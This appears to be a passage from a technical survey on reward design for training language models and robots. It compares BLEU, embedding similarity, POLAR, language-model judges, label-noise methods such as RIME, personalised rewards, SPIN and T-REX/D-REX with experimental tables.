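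Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and others less probable. Only differences within the group matter, so the low BLEU scores of long answers do no harm. If a group contained only the two responses about financial advice, their scores of 8.7 and 2.7 would become advantages of 1 and −1. The drawback is that a group with nearly equal scores also gets large advantages, even if the differences are mostly noise.

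The researchers began with 50,000 prompts from a public dataset whose reference answers come partly from people and partly from models. They kept the 5,000 hardest prompts, meaning those on which the untrained model's answers had the lowest BLEU scores. In a smaller test with 1,000 prompts, a model with 7 billion parameters averaged 45.3 on four benchmarks after training on the hardest prompts, 40.7 after training on random ones and 33.4 after training on the easiest. The last score was slightly below the model's score without any training.

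In the main comparison, all methods used the same prompts, and GPT-4.1-mini graded the answers. The table shows averages over the four benchmarks.

| Starting model | Before | Fine-tuning, one pass | Fine-tuning, equal steps | Reward model | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3 | 40.0 | 45.8 | 45.9 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 30.1 | 32.2 | 37.7 | 36.2 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.1 | 33.2 | 32.1 | 31.6 | 32.2 |

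Models trained with BLEU as the reward score within about two and a half points of those trained with the reward model for every starting model, and slightly higher for Llama. Reinforcement learning alone does not explain the gain, since random rewards left the 7B model about where it started and made the 3B model worse. But supervised fine-tuning on the same references does as well as BLEU or better with the same number of training steps. On these benchmarks, the references seem to matter more than turning them into a reward.

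Other measures favour BLEU somewhat more. The BLEU policy's answers contained a higher share of facts that a web search could confirm than the reward-model policy's on two of three question sets, and about the same share on the third. Two people also compared 120 pairs of answers from the two policies. One judged the BLEU policy's answer better or tied in 67.5 per cent of cases, and the other in 52.5 per cent. Both judges were co-authors, although neither had seen any outputs beforehand.

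The dataset's own references worked better than those from a top model. Training with them gave an average of 45.3, and using five sources at once gave 44.2. References from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which then led the Chatbot Arena ranking, gave only 34.6, which is no real improvement. Gemini's answers averaged about 670 tokens, but the policy could write at most 512 during training, so the penalty for short responses may have distorted the reward. References may need to suit the policy's limits as well as be good.

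*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) reports a much larger gap in favour of reward models. Its Llama-3.1-8B model, trained with a strong reward model, beat the BLEUBERI version by roughly 13 points on open-ended benchmarks. The winning model also writes out its reasoning before it answers, but in a related pair of runs this raised the average by only about two points, from 54.7 to 57.1. Different teams trained the two models, so other differences may have contributed. Still, the result suggests that BLEU matched the reward model used in the BLEUBERI tests but falls short of the best ones available.

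The choice of overlap measure also matters. *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* (2025) trained a model to answer spoken questions, using BLEU, ROUGE or METEOR as the reward. All three are ways of counting shared words. Each reward produced the best score on its own measure, usually with lower scores on the others, and BLEU gave the best average. The paper also tested adding the reference itself to the group of responses that GRPO compares. This helped with speech translation, which the model had already learned, but hurt question answering, which was new to it.

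### Comparing meanings

Embeddings, the meaning vectors that RoboCLIP used to compare videos, can also compare texts. A reward based on them can recognise a paraphrase that shares few words with the reference. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax*, used such a reward to improve the Tibetan of Qwen3-4B, a small language model. Let s be the cosine similarity between the vectors of the response and the reference. The reward for meaning is

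R_sim = 0 if s ≤ τ, and (s − τ) / (1 − τ) if s > τ

The threshold τ is roughly the similarity that the model reaches after brief fine-tuning, so only answers above that level receive a reward. If τ is 0.6, a similarity of 0.8 gives a reward of 0.5.

The embedding model works in both Tibetan and Chinese, so a response that mixes the two can still be close in meaning to the reference. A second reward, R_lang, is therefore 1 if the response keeps to the right script and 0 if it mixes languages. The total is 1.5 × R_sim + R_lang. Because the two rewards are added, the language check is a strong incentive rather than the hard constraint Zhang and colleagues describe. With τ at 0.6, a mixed response with a similarity of 0.95 scores 1.31, more than the 1.19 for a purely Tibetan one with a similarity of 0.65.

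They compared this method with supervised fine-tuning on the same data, for translation between Tibetan and Chinese and for writing Tibetan headlines. They also tested Chinese reading comprehension, to see how much existing ability the model lost under each method.

| | Translation, fine-tuning | Translation, similarity reward | Headlines, fine-tuning | Headlines, similarity reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
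| Word overlap (BLEU or ROUGE) | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Preferred by GPT-5.2 | 59% | 34% | 35% | 51% |
| Chinese reading comprehension | 41.8 | 47.0 | 44.2 | 45.1 |

The similarity reward did better on headlines, where many different answers are acceptable, and fine-tuning did better on translation. Fine-tuning also produced higher embedding similarity, the quantity the similarity policy was trained to increase, probably because it changed the model far more, with a learning rate 40 times as high and three passes through the data instead of one. The smaller change to the model may also explain why the similarity policy kept more of its ability in Chinese, so the experiment doesn't show that the reward itself protects existing abilities.

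An ablation on the translation task varied the reward while keeping the algorithm and data fixed. The policy reached an embedding similarity of 0.72 with the embedding reward and language check, 0.64 when BLEU replaced the embeddings, and 0.62 when the reward included both. With BLEU and embeddings but no language check, similarity fell to 0.23. Scoring by embedding similarity favours a policy trained to maximise it. But adding BLEU to the reward should not have lowered the score so much if the two measures favoured the same translations.

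### POLAR: learning what counts as close

Cosine similarity treats every difference in meaning alike, whether or not it affects quality. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, instead trained a network to measure the kind of closeness that matters. They call the method POLAR, for policy discriminative learning. The network reads a prompt x, a reference a and a candidate b, and gives the candidate a score r(x, a, b). Building and using it takes three stages:

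1. **Pre-training on authorship.** The software takes the opening of a text and picks two language models at random from a pool of 184, which includes 78 snapshots of one model during its training. One model writes two continuations, A₁ and A₂, and the other writes one, B₁. With A₁ as the reference, the network learns to score A₂ above B₁. No person labels anything.
2. **Tuning on human rankings.** People rank three responses to each of 150,000 prompts. The best response serves as the reference, and the network learns to score the second-best above the worst.
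3. **Training a policy.** For each of 1.25 million prompts, GPT-4o, o1 or one of two DeepSeek models writes a reference. The policy writes its own response, POLAR's score for it is the reward, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm does the rest.

The two losses are

pre-training loss = −log σ( r(x, A₁, A₂) − r(x, A₁, B₁) )

tuning loss = −log σ( r(x, best, second) − r(x, best, worst) )

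Both are Bradley–Terry losses, so POLAR belongs to both categories. It rewards closeness to a reference, but it learns what counts as close from rankings. Unlike GAIL's discriminator, POLAR learns from many models at once and stays fixed while the policy trains.

The theoretical motivation comes from the formula behind direct preference optimisation, which recovers a reward by comparing that reward's optimal policy with the starting model. Dou and colleagues reason that a network that measures the difference between the current policy and a target policy can replace a reward model. This is closer to an analogy than a proof, because one response from each model is little evidence of how often either model would produce it.

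On the strawberry question, with "There are 3 r's in the word strawberry" as the reference, POLAR gives an exact copy 0.7 and "The word strawberry contains 3 r's" −1.3. It gives the near-copy with the wrong number −9.5, avoiding the mistake that BLEU makes. But a correct answer that first spells out the word and counts the letters gets only −6.5. POLAR's scores still depend on the reference's style as well as its content, so it may penalise good answers written in another style.

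The scores were closer for a request for a witty one-sentence summary of the novel *Dune*. An original and accurate joke scored −6.9. A near-copy of the reference that replaced the spice and giant sandworms with magic and dark wizards scored −7.7, higher than an accurate summary that lacked wit, which scored −8.6.

### What POLAR adds

Dou and colleagues trained four policies with POLAR and with several ordinary reward models, and also fine-tuned three of the policies directly on the same references. The strongest ordinary reward model, WorldPM, was ten times as large as POLAR. The table shows averages over 20 benchmarks.

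| Starting policy | Before | Fine-tuning on references | WorldPM, 72B | POLAR, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3-8B | 56.5 | 56.4 | 60.5 | 63.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.4 | not tested | 49.6 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.0 | 54.7 | 58.8 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.5 | 65.8 | 67.2 | 70.5 |

Fine-tuning on the references brought almost no gain, unlike in the BLEUBERI experiments. It improved some chat scores but lowered scores in mathematics and, for the two Qwen models, in coding. Developers had already trained these policies extensively, whereas the BLEUBERI experiments started from raw or lightly tuned models, which probably had more to gain from copying good answers. When a policy has already been trained extensively, a reward for closeness can use the references without forcing the policy to reproduce them word for word.

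The comparison with WorldPM is less fair, because POLAR is given an answer from a leading model each time it scores a response. Dou and colleagues also tested the rival reward models with the references inserted into the prompt, and reported whichever version did better. The rivals usually did worse with references, but they had not been trained to use them. An ablation on InternLM3-8B is fairer, because it trained all the reward models on the same human rankings and removed POLAR's special features one at a time. Accuracy here is the share of human preferences that the reward model predicts correctly.

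| Reward model | Policy, 1.8B reward model | Policy, 7B reward model | Accuracy, 1.8B | Accuracy, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reference, no pre-training | 57.6 | 59.7 | 63.3% | 70.8% |
| Reference, no pre-training | 59.5 | 60.8 | 72.6% | 76.5% |
| Reference and pre-training (POLAR) | 62.6 | 63.2 | 74.0% | 76.3% |

Showing the network a reference raises the policy's score by one to two points, and pre-training adds another two to three. Most of the improvement in accuracy comes from the reference. At 7B, pre-training leaves accuracy unchanged but still produces a better policy. Accuracy on preference pairs therefore does not reliably predict how useful a reward will be in training, which is also a reason for caution about BLEU's 74.2 per cent accuracy.

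In the accuracy test, POLAR received the response that people had ranked highest of three and had to predict which of the other two they had ranked higher. The 1.8B version was right 74.0 per cent of the time. A rival 27B reward model reached 72.4 per cent without the reference and 70.6 per cent with it. Cosine similarity to the reference, using OpenAI's strongest embedding model, reached 65.5 per cent. POLAR trained without human rankings reached 66.3 per cent, so knowing which model probably wrote a response is evidently not enough to judge whether it is good.

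Some of the larger gains that Dou and colleagues emphasise come from small samples. On science and engineering questions, the 7B version scored 81.0 per cent, compared with 54.8 per cent for the competing 27B model. These scores are consistent with 68 and 46 correct answers on a set of just 84 questions. A gap that wide is unlikely to be due to chance, but its exact size is uncertain.

POLAR's savings on labels are also hard to judge. POLAR used 150,000 labelled examples, while WorldPM used about 15 million. For Skywork, another rival, the POLAR paper gives 40 million examples in one place and 80,000 preference pairs in another, and the lower number is smaller than POLAR's. Pre-training the 7B version of POLAR took about a week on 912 specialised processors. Each new prompt also needs a reference answer, although early trials suggest that an answer to a different prompt with similar reasoning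 may sometimes work.

### Language models as judges

A developer can skip the special training and ask a general language model whether a response agrees with the reference. This is now common for reasoning tasks, where the reference is a known correct answer and a response counts as close if its final answer means the same thing. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measured how reliable these judgements are. It contains 1,000 questions in mathematics, logic and general reasoning, each with a reference answer, one correct response and one incorrect response, so a judge that guessed at random would be right half the time. At least two people checked every response.

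The best judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, was right in 95.9 per cent of cases, and several others passed 94 per cent. A widely used program that compares answers by fixed rules was right in 67 per cent, mostly because it handled multiple-choice questions and answers in words poorly. Small models were much less accurate than the best judges. Llama-3.2-3B reached 61 per cent, so using a small judge to save computing time can make the judgements much less accurate.

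Removing the reference from the judge's prompt lowered accuracy for every model except the smallest, usually by 5 to 19 points. Qwen3-32B, for example, fell from 95.8 to 78.9 per cent. The judge and the responses stayed the same, so this is direct evidence that references help. Even with the reference, judges made mistakes when equivalent answers looked different. They rejected lists with the right values in another order, and formulas that matched the reference only after simplification.

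A harder version of the test contains 1,000 responses on which five good judges had split three to two. gpt-oss-120b and a specialised 32B judge were the most accurate, both at 87.9 per cent. GPT-4o scored 72.6 per cent, barely better than the 70.9 per cent a judge would score by rejecting everything, since 709 of the responses are wrong. Yan and colleagues also noticed that larger models tend to accept wrong answers. This is the more dangerous error in a reward, because a policy can learn to produce whatever the judge wrongly accepts.

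When the same small model was trained on mathematics with each of five judges of different quality, accurate judges such as gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-4B produced clear gains on three mathematics tests. Weak judges sometimes left the model worse than before training.

VerifyBench leaves out proofs and open-ended questions, so it doesn't measure how well a judge compares two essays or two pieces of advice. Fabbri, Joty and Cohan (2026) studied such cases in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*. References from leading models made weaker judges substantially more accurate, and high-quality references, such as answers written by people, also improved stronger judges. They then had models improve themselves using their own reference-guided judgements. This worked better than fine-tuning on the references or using judgements made without them, and about as well as training with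 ArmoRM, a strong reward model.

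## How much wrong and conflicting labels matter

Language-model judges and people both make mistakes, and researchers disagree about how much these mistakes damage a policy. Critics of rewards fitted to rankings call them fragile, because a reversed label changes a confident reward model much more than a correct label does. They can also point to SARA, whose scores barely changed when experimenters reversed a fifth of the labels. Defenders reply that random mistakes mostly cancel out with enough labels.

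### Random errors with unlimited labels

Suppose careful labellers would choose clip A over clip B with probability P, and software then reverses a random share ε of the labels. The share of labels that favour A becomes

P′ = (1 − ε)P + ε(1 − P), which is the same as P′ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(P − ½)

If the true reward gap is 2, P is 0.881. With 20 per cent of the labels reversed, P′ is 0.8 × 0.881 + 0.2 × 0.119, or about 0.729. The fitted gap is then log(0.729/0.271), or about 0.99, which is about half the true gap. The fitted gap keeps the same sign as the true gap for any error rate below 50 per cent. The table gives the fitted gap for other cases.

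| Labels reversed | True gap of 1 | True gap of 2 | True gap of 5 | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.78 | 1.42 | 2.14 | 2.20 |
| 20% | 0.57 | 0.99 | 1.36 | 1.39 |
| 40% | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.41 |

Large reward gaps shrink the most, because no fitted gap can exceed log((1 − ε)/ε). The shrinkage matters mainly in reinforcement learning with a drift penalty, where smaller gaps keep the policy closer to the starting model, much as a larger β would.

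Some developers shrink the gaps on purpose. *STAR* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shrinks them with soft (or smoothed) labels to stop reward models from overfitting when labels are few. On average, random errors affect the loss in the same way as soft labels with a target of 1 − ε.

A developer who knows the error rate can also undo the shrinkage. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of direct preference optimisation that does this:

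corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss for the recorded label − ε × loss for the opposite label] / (1 − 2ε)

This equals the loss on the clean labels when averaged over random reversals. The denominator is zero at an error rate of 50 per cent, because the labels then contain no information.

### Too few labels

Real datasets often contain only one label per pair. With a true reward gap of 2, a single label favours the worse clip 12 per cent of the time, or 27 per cent if software reverses a fifth of the labels. A majority vote of five people is wrong 1.4 per cent of the time without the reversals and 13 per cent with them. As a rule of thumb, if ε is the error rate, finding the better clip takes about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels as it would without errors. This is about 3 times as many at a 20 per cent error rate, 6 times at 30 per cent and 25 times at 40 per cent.

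In *RIME*, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) measured how much extra labels help in online robot control when the method already filters out suspect labels. With 30 per cent of labels reversed, doubling the number of labels raised success at pressing a button from 39 to 80 per cent. With 20 per cent reversed, doubling the number raised success by only one point, from 92 per cent.

Developers don't need many labels for each pair, because networks can pool information across pairs. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that noisy comparisons can identify a nearly optimal response. Their construction compares every pair among m responses once and scores each response by its share of wins. With 300,000 comparisons, m is 774, so each score averages 773 labels and individual mistakes have little effect.

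They also show that the best achievable improvement grows roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, provided the policy may move far enough from its starting point. Noise changes the constant in their guarantee but not this growth rate. The formula also fitted their experiments with noisy labels, in which a large reward model replaced human labellers. But growth is slow, and going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises √(log M) by only about 40 per cent. The simulated labellers also made most of their mistakes on near-ties, where mistakes do the least harm.

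Random errors therefore do harm when labels are scarce or when the network is flexible enough to memorise individual mistakes. They also do harm by shrinking the gaps between rewards, but with unlimited labels they don't reverse the ranking.

### Keeping only the order

If the order of rewards survives random errors, a reward model could aim for the order alone. Sun and colleagues call a fitted reward r̂ order-consistent with the true reward r if, for any two responses,

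(r̂₁ − r̂₂)(r₁ − r₂) > 0

A Bradley–Terry model is one way to pursue this, and their classifier of single responses is another. Each label that prefers A to B becomes two separate training examples for the classifier, "A wins" and "B loses". The reward is the classifier's log-odds that a response wins.

A model that agrees closely enough with the labels must also get most of the true order right, but the theorem that proves this applies only if the model disagrees with fewer than 15 per cent of the labels. If a fifth of the labels are wrong, even a perfect ranking disagrees with a fifth of them, so the theorem does not cover such data.

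In the experiments, simulated labellers judged 40,000 pairs of responses. Their overall error rates ranged from 5 to 38 per cent, and they made more errors when the two responses were closer in quality. The researchers then used each reward model to pick the best of 500 responses. Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than about 10 per cent of the labels were wrong, but the quality of the classifiers' picks fell less as errors became more common.

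The classifier fits a score without measuring similarity to anything. Like SARA, it ignores which response beat which, so some of SARA's tolerance for errors may come from discarding the pairs rather than from rewarding similarity.

Sun and his co-authors also point out that the error rate depends on the pairs as well as the labellers. In one of their examples, labellers get 67 per cent of pairs right when responses are similar in quality, and 84 per cent when the spread in quality is about three times as large. Comparing answers to different prompts widens the spread, and produced better reward models in their tests. But a reward model did the labelling in those tests, and people may find it harder to compare answers to different prompts, such as a recipe and a poem.

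### How often human labels are wrong

Estimates of human error vary widely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* puts most real annotation noise between 5 and 20 per cent. Cheng and his co-authors asked five students with no robotics training to judge Hopper's backflips, and nearly 40 per cent of their labels contradicted an expert's reward formula. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that 60 and 55 per cent of human labels contradict the task's reward in two datasets in which a simulated hand twirls a pen.

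These figures measure how often the labels disagree with a formula, and a disagreement isn't always an error. Random slips can't easily explain a rate of 60 per cent, since tossing a coin would give 50. The labellers may have cared about something the formula leaves out, so that some of the "wrong" labels correctly record what they wanted. The effect on a policy scored by the formula is the same either way, because a reward model fitted to mostly reversed labels will learn a reversed ranking.

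### Repairing the pairwise approach

RIME, a method by Cheng and his co-authors, relies on the fact that networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual errors. It therefore treats a label as suspect if the reward model gives it a very low probability, p. RIME trains on labels whose −log p is below a moving threshold, ignores most of those above it, and reverses any label with p below 0.001. The threshold starts high, which lets more labels through, because an untrained model's probabilities are unreliable. RIME also trains the reward model on an exploration bonus before any labels arrive, which gives the filter a better starting point.

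The table compares RIME with simpler fixes when 30 per cent of the labels are reversed. All of them build on PEBBLE, a standard online method with no protection against label errors.

| Method | Walker (return) | Quadruped (return) | Button press (success) | Hammer (success) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 431 | 125 | 22% | 9% |
| Smoothed labels | 425 | 117 | 28% | 4% |
| Dropping high-loss pairs | 572 | 295 | 74% | 38% |
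| RIME | 741 | 301 | 80% | 59% |

Smoothing hardly helps, perhaps because the random errors have already shrunk the gaps. Dropping the pairs with the highest loss achieves most of RIME's gain on two of the four tasks. But dropping pairs had an advantage because the limit was set at 30 per cent, exactly the true error rate, which a developer would not normally know. Results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 42 points for RIME on the hammer task.

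Another approach is to treat the reward as uncertain. Xue and colleagues (2024) encode behaviour in a latent space, a compressed description that their method keeps close to a fixed probability distribution, and estimate the reward's uncertainty there. This limits how much inconsistent labels can change the learned reward. According to Cheng and colleagues, the method needed about 100 times as many labels as they used for RIME.

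*PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines several reward models, called experts, by averaging their rewards with weights that a small network computes from the trajectory. The labels came from 100 crowd workers and covered six D4RL locomotion datasets. Policies scored an average of 84.3 with four experts and 77.4 with one. After the researchers reversed a further 30 per cent of the labels, the four-expert version kept 88 per cent of its score and the single expert kept 74 per cent. An offline version of RIME kept about the same share of its score as the four-expert version, but it scored only 67.3 before the reversal, partly because its simpler reward model judges each step in isolation.

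Yuan and his co-authors think that the experts specialise in different labellers' criteria. The advantage over a single expert almost disappeared when the labels came from only ten people, which supports this. But the weights on the experts depend on the trajectory, not the labeller, so PrefMoE still gives each trajectory one reward and cannot satisfy two people who rank the same pair differently.

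### Errors that share a pattern

Random errors preserve the ranking because they are equally likely in every pair. Suppose instead that steady hopping is compared with a dramatic lunge in a quarter of the pairs, and that labellers get 80 per cent of those pairs wrong and all the others right. The overall error rate is still 20 per cent, but the fitted reward places the lunge above steady hopping by log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. More labels of the same kind would make the estimate of this gap more precise without correcting the ranking.

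In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li and colleagues tested RIME on label errors that depend on the clips. Software labelled pairs by their true returns, then reversed labels according to several patterns. The table shows HalfCheetah's returns with RIME and with PEBBLE, averaged over five runs.

| Which labels are wrong | RIME, 10% wrong | PEBBLE, 10% wrong | RIME, 40% wrong | PEBBLE, 40% wrong |
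|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs | 652 | 635 | 309 | 234 |
| Pairs with nearly equal predicted rewards | 550 | 673 | 2 | 188 |
| Similar clips with nearly equal predicted rewards | 562 | 672 | 0 | 280 |
| Pairs with a large difference in torque | 642 | 600 | 114 | 135 |

RIME beats PEBBLE on random errors but performs very poorly on some errors that follow a pattern. When the reward model predicts a near-tie, it assigns a wrong label a probability close to one half, which is too high to mark the label as suspect. RIME's filter then probably keeps the wrong labels and discards some correct ones.

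Patterned errors can do less harm than random ones. On a simulated walker, RIME did better with torque-related errors than with random ones at every error rate tested. The researchers suggest that RIME's filter finds errors more easily when they share an obvious feature.

With 10 per cent of labels wrong, patterned errors led to a lower return than random ones in 83 per cent of comparisons across three robots and eight patterns. The share was 46 per cent with 20 per cent of labels wrong, and between 67 and 75 per cent at higher error rates. All eight comparisons for a robot use the same random-error result, so if that result is unusually good, patterned errors can look worse in all eight. The researchers also tuned one of the patterns to do the most damage. They report that RIME failed to come first among four methods in 94 per cent of cases on HalfCheetah, 63 per cent on the walker and 56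 per cent on a four-legged robot. If all four methods were equally good, each would fail to come first 75 per cent of the time, so only the HalfCheetah figure counts against RIME.

The error rate alone is therefore a poor predictor of how much wrong labels harm the policy. Li and his co-authors also had a small vision-language model judge how well a cart balanced a pole. It got 46 per cent of the labels wrong, yet the policy trained on them reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of errors was random. Most of the model's mistakes were on nearly identical images. A label changes the reward model in proportion to the difference between the two clips' gradients, which is close to zero when the clips are nearly identical.

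None of these experiments includes a similarity reward, but the lunge example suggests when one might do better. If good hopping is compared with falling over in the other three quarters of the pairs, the preferred set contains 80 per cent good hopping and 20 per cent lunges, the same mix as in the toy example for SARA with 20 per cent wrong labels. A reward based on the set's average therefore ranks good hopping above the lunge, whereas the Bradley–Terry model does not. Sun's classifier would score the two behaviours equally, because each wins 80 per cent of its comparisons.

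But the set average scores good hopping higher only because good hopping is more common in the set. It would do the same even if the lunge were better and the labels were correct. It would also fail if most pairs contained a lunge, since lunges would then dominate the preferred set. SARA's encoder, which learns from the same faulty labels, might do worse than a plain average. Using a single demonstration avoids label errors, but a person who finds lunges impressive may also choose a recording of one.

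### When people really disagree

Conflicting labels can come from people who make no mistakes. As in the earlier example of short and detailed answers, you can't tell honest disagreement from careless clicks by looking at pooled labels. If 40 per cent of users have exactly opposite preferences to the rest, the fitted gap shrinks as much as it would with 40 per cent random errors. A filter may therefore discard a minority's honest preferences as noise. Yuan and colleagues similarly suspect that their filter removed informative labels on ambiguous pairs in robot-arm tasks, where filtering left average success at about 62 per cent.

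Separating disagreement from error requires a record of who gave each label. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, use such records in a method called PREC, which learns a few reward models, each for a group of users. They have devices such as powered exoskeletons in mind, where a manufacturer would struggle to validate a separate policy for every user. People label single clips as good or bad instead of comparing pairs. PREC then works as follows:

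1. An encoder learns to predict how the robot's state will change, without seeing any labels, so label errors cannot distort it.
2. The software assigns each user to the reward model that best explains their labels.
3. Each reward model trains mainly on its own users' labels, with a small weight on everyone else's so that a small group doesn't overfit. The software repeats the last two steps.
4. An offline algorithm trains one policy per group.

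The researchers simulated 30 users who cared to different degrees about qualities such as stability and energy efficiency. Each user labelled 50 or 100 clips. Policies for three or five groups satisfied users better than one shared policy or 30 individual ones, both on average and among the least satisfied 30 per cent. This pattern largely held when simulated mistakes changed 16 or 28 per cent of the labels. Individual policies did worse because each had few labels, and the shared policy did worse because it averaged over conflicting tastes. The researchers have not yet tested PREC with real people, who may not fall into such neat groups.

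Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, give each user i an ideal point a_i and reward responses for being close to it. In one version, the reward for response x is

r_i(x) = −‖f(x) − f(a_i)‖², where a_i = w_i1 p₁ + … + w_iK p_K

All users share the network f, which also takes the prompt as input, and the K prototype points p₁ to p_K. Each user i has separate weights w_i1 to w_iK, which are non-negative and add up to 1. PAL learns the network, prototypes and weights from pairwise comparisons. With a logistic curve for the choice probabilities, it is a Bradley–Terry model whose score is a distance. Its reward is therefore both a similarity reward and one fitted to rankings, although nobody supplied the ideal point as an example. PAL learns only K weights for a new user, so a few wrong labels can move that user's ideal point only within the range that the prototypes span.

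In a test on summaries, most simulated users preferred longer summaries and a minority preferred shorter ones. PAL, with two prototypes and the version of its reward based on cosine similarity, predicted 93 per cent of choices by users in the training data and 92 per cent of choices by new users, after ten labels from each. A personalised form of direct preference optimisation reached 91 per cent for users in the training data but only 55 per cent for new ones. Length alone determined every preference in this test, which suits a method with two prototypes. People who weigh accuracy, tone and length differently would be a much harder test.

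## Whether a policy can do better than its references

PAL learns where its ideal points lie, so they need not match any real response. A demonstration, by contrast, is a fixed recording that includes the demonstrator's mistakes. If the best available clip shows Hopper hopping with a lurch, a similarity reward is highest for a robot that lurches in the same way. Critics of similarity rewards conclude that the references limit how good the policy can become. A reward fitted to rankings has no such limit. If people rank faster hopping above slower hopping, the reward can keep rising at speeds that nobody has demonstrated. Supporters of similarity rewards reply that a policy can improve a lot before it reaches the limit, and that fitted rewards are least reliable beyond it.

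### Where matching stops

The ceiling has an exact form in SPIN (self-play fine-tuning), a method for language models that Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, introduced. SPIN starts from a fine-tuned model and repeats two steps:

1. The current model π_t writes its own response y′ to each prompt x in the fine-tuning data, which also contain a reference response y.
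2. A new model, π_{t+1}, learns to favour the reference over that response, by minimising the loss of direct preference optimisation with π_t in place of the starting model π₀ and λ in place of β.

The reference always counts as the winner and the model's own response as the loser, so nobody has to compare anything.

Once the model produces each response as often as the references do, y and y′ come from the same distribution. No change to the model can then separate them on average, and training stops. Chen and colleagues prove this, and also that with a suitable λ training does not stop earlier. If p(y|x) is the share of references that give response y, the exact result of one round is

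π_{t+1}(y|x) ∝ π_t(y|x) × [p(y|x) / π_t(y|x)]^(1/λ)

Suppose 30 per cent of the references for some prompt contain a certain error, but the current model makes that error only 10 per cent of the time. Training with λ = 2 makes the model worse, raising its error rate to 18 per cent after one round and close to 30 per cent after further rounds.

Most models start below their references, and the ceiling may matter little for them. Chen and colleagues ran four rounds on a 7-billion-parameter model, using 50,000 prompts from data it had already been trained on. Its average on six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 63.2. The first round added 2.7 points, the second 1.3 and the last two about 1.0 together. After two rounds, the model scored higher than one trained by direct preference optimisation on about 62,000 pairs judged by GPT-4. The shrinking gains fit the theorem, although a model can also stop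 improving for other reasons. Chen and colleagues accept that a fixed set of references limits the result and suggest using targets that change during training.

### Continuing a trend beyond the data

A reward fitted to preferences can favour behaviour beyond the best reference, which may or may not be an improvement. Suppose the reward model's only feature is the robot's speed v, so the reward is w × v. People compare recordings at 1, 2 and 3 metres per second and rank the faster ones higher, so the fitted w is positive. If the robot can reach 6 metres per second, the fitted reward is highest at 6, while closeness to the best recording, −|v − 3|, is highest at 3. We can't tell from the rankings whether people would prefer 6 to 3, because no recording was faster than 3.

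| Reward | Speed of the trained policy | Quality if faster is always better | Quality if high speeds cause falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the best recording | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Fitted to the ranking | 6 | 6 | 0 |

In the last column, quality equals speed up to 4 metres per second and then drops by 2 for each extra metre per second. The recordings and rankings are identical in both cases, so a developer can't find out which case applies by collecting more labels for the same recordings. Somebody has to let the robot run faster and judge the result, as people did in the online training loop of Christiano and his co-authors.

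In their D-REX paper, Brown and colleagues prove a condition under which a policy trained on a linear reward is certain to exceed the average return of the demonstrations:

optimal return − average return of the demonstrations > d + 2e / (1 − γ)

Here d is the largest difference between the discounted feature totals of the learned and optimal policies, and e is the largest error of the fitted reward in any state. A clumsy demonstrator makes the left side larger, so the condition is easier to meet. With γ at 0.99, the last term is 200 times e. In the speed example with w = 1, e is 0 if faster is always better, and the condition holds. If high speeds cause falls, e is 6, because the fitted reward at top speed is 6 and the true quality is 0. The left side is then 200 and the right side at least 1,200, so the condition fails. The theorem depends on the error in every state, including those far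 from the recordings, and the recordings alone cannot bound that error.

### Experiments with ranked demonstrations

The main experimental evidence that a policy can outperform its demonstrator comes from *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019). The paper introduced T-REX, which learns from demonstrations ranked from worst to best. Older methods looked for a reward that made the demonstrations appear nearly optimal, but a reward of zero everywhere does that for any demonstration. Even one ranked pair rules out the zero reward, because it would score both demonstrations equally.

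For each Atari game, the researchers recorded 12 playthroughs by an agent at different stages of its training and ranked them by score. The ranking gives only 66 pairs, so T-REX cuts the recordings into short clips and labels each clip with the rank of its playthrough. For most games, the researchers trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on about 6,000 pairs of clips, with the score hidden from the images. They then trained a new agent on the frozen reward, with no further human input.

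On the Atari games, D-REX ran its cloned policy at five noise levels, from almost no noise to fully random play, and collected 20 games at each level. The table compares the average score of each trained policy with the score of the best demonstration it learned from.

| Game | T-REX: best demonstration | T-REX: policy | D-REX: best demonstration | D-REX: policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
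| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | not tested | not tested |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games, and D-REX did so in six of seven games and on two robot tasks. These results somewhat overstate both methods' performance, because they come from the best of three training runs as judged by the true score.

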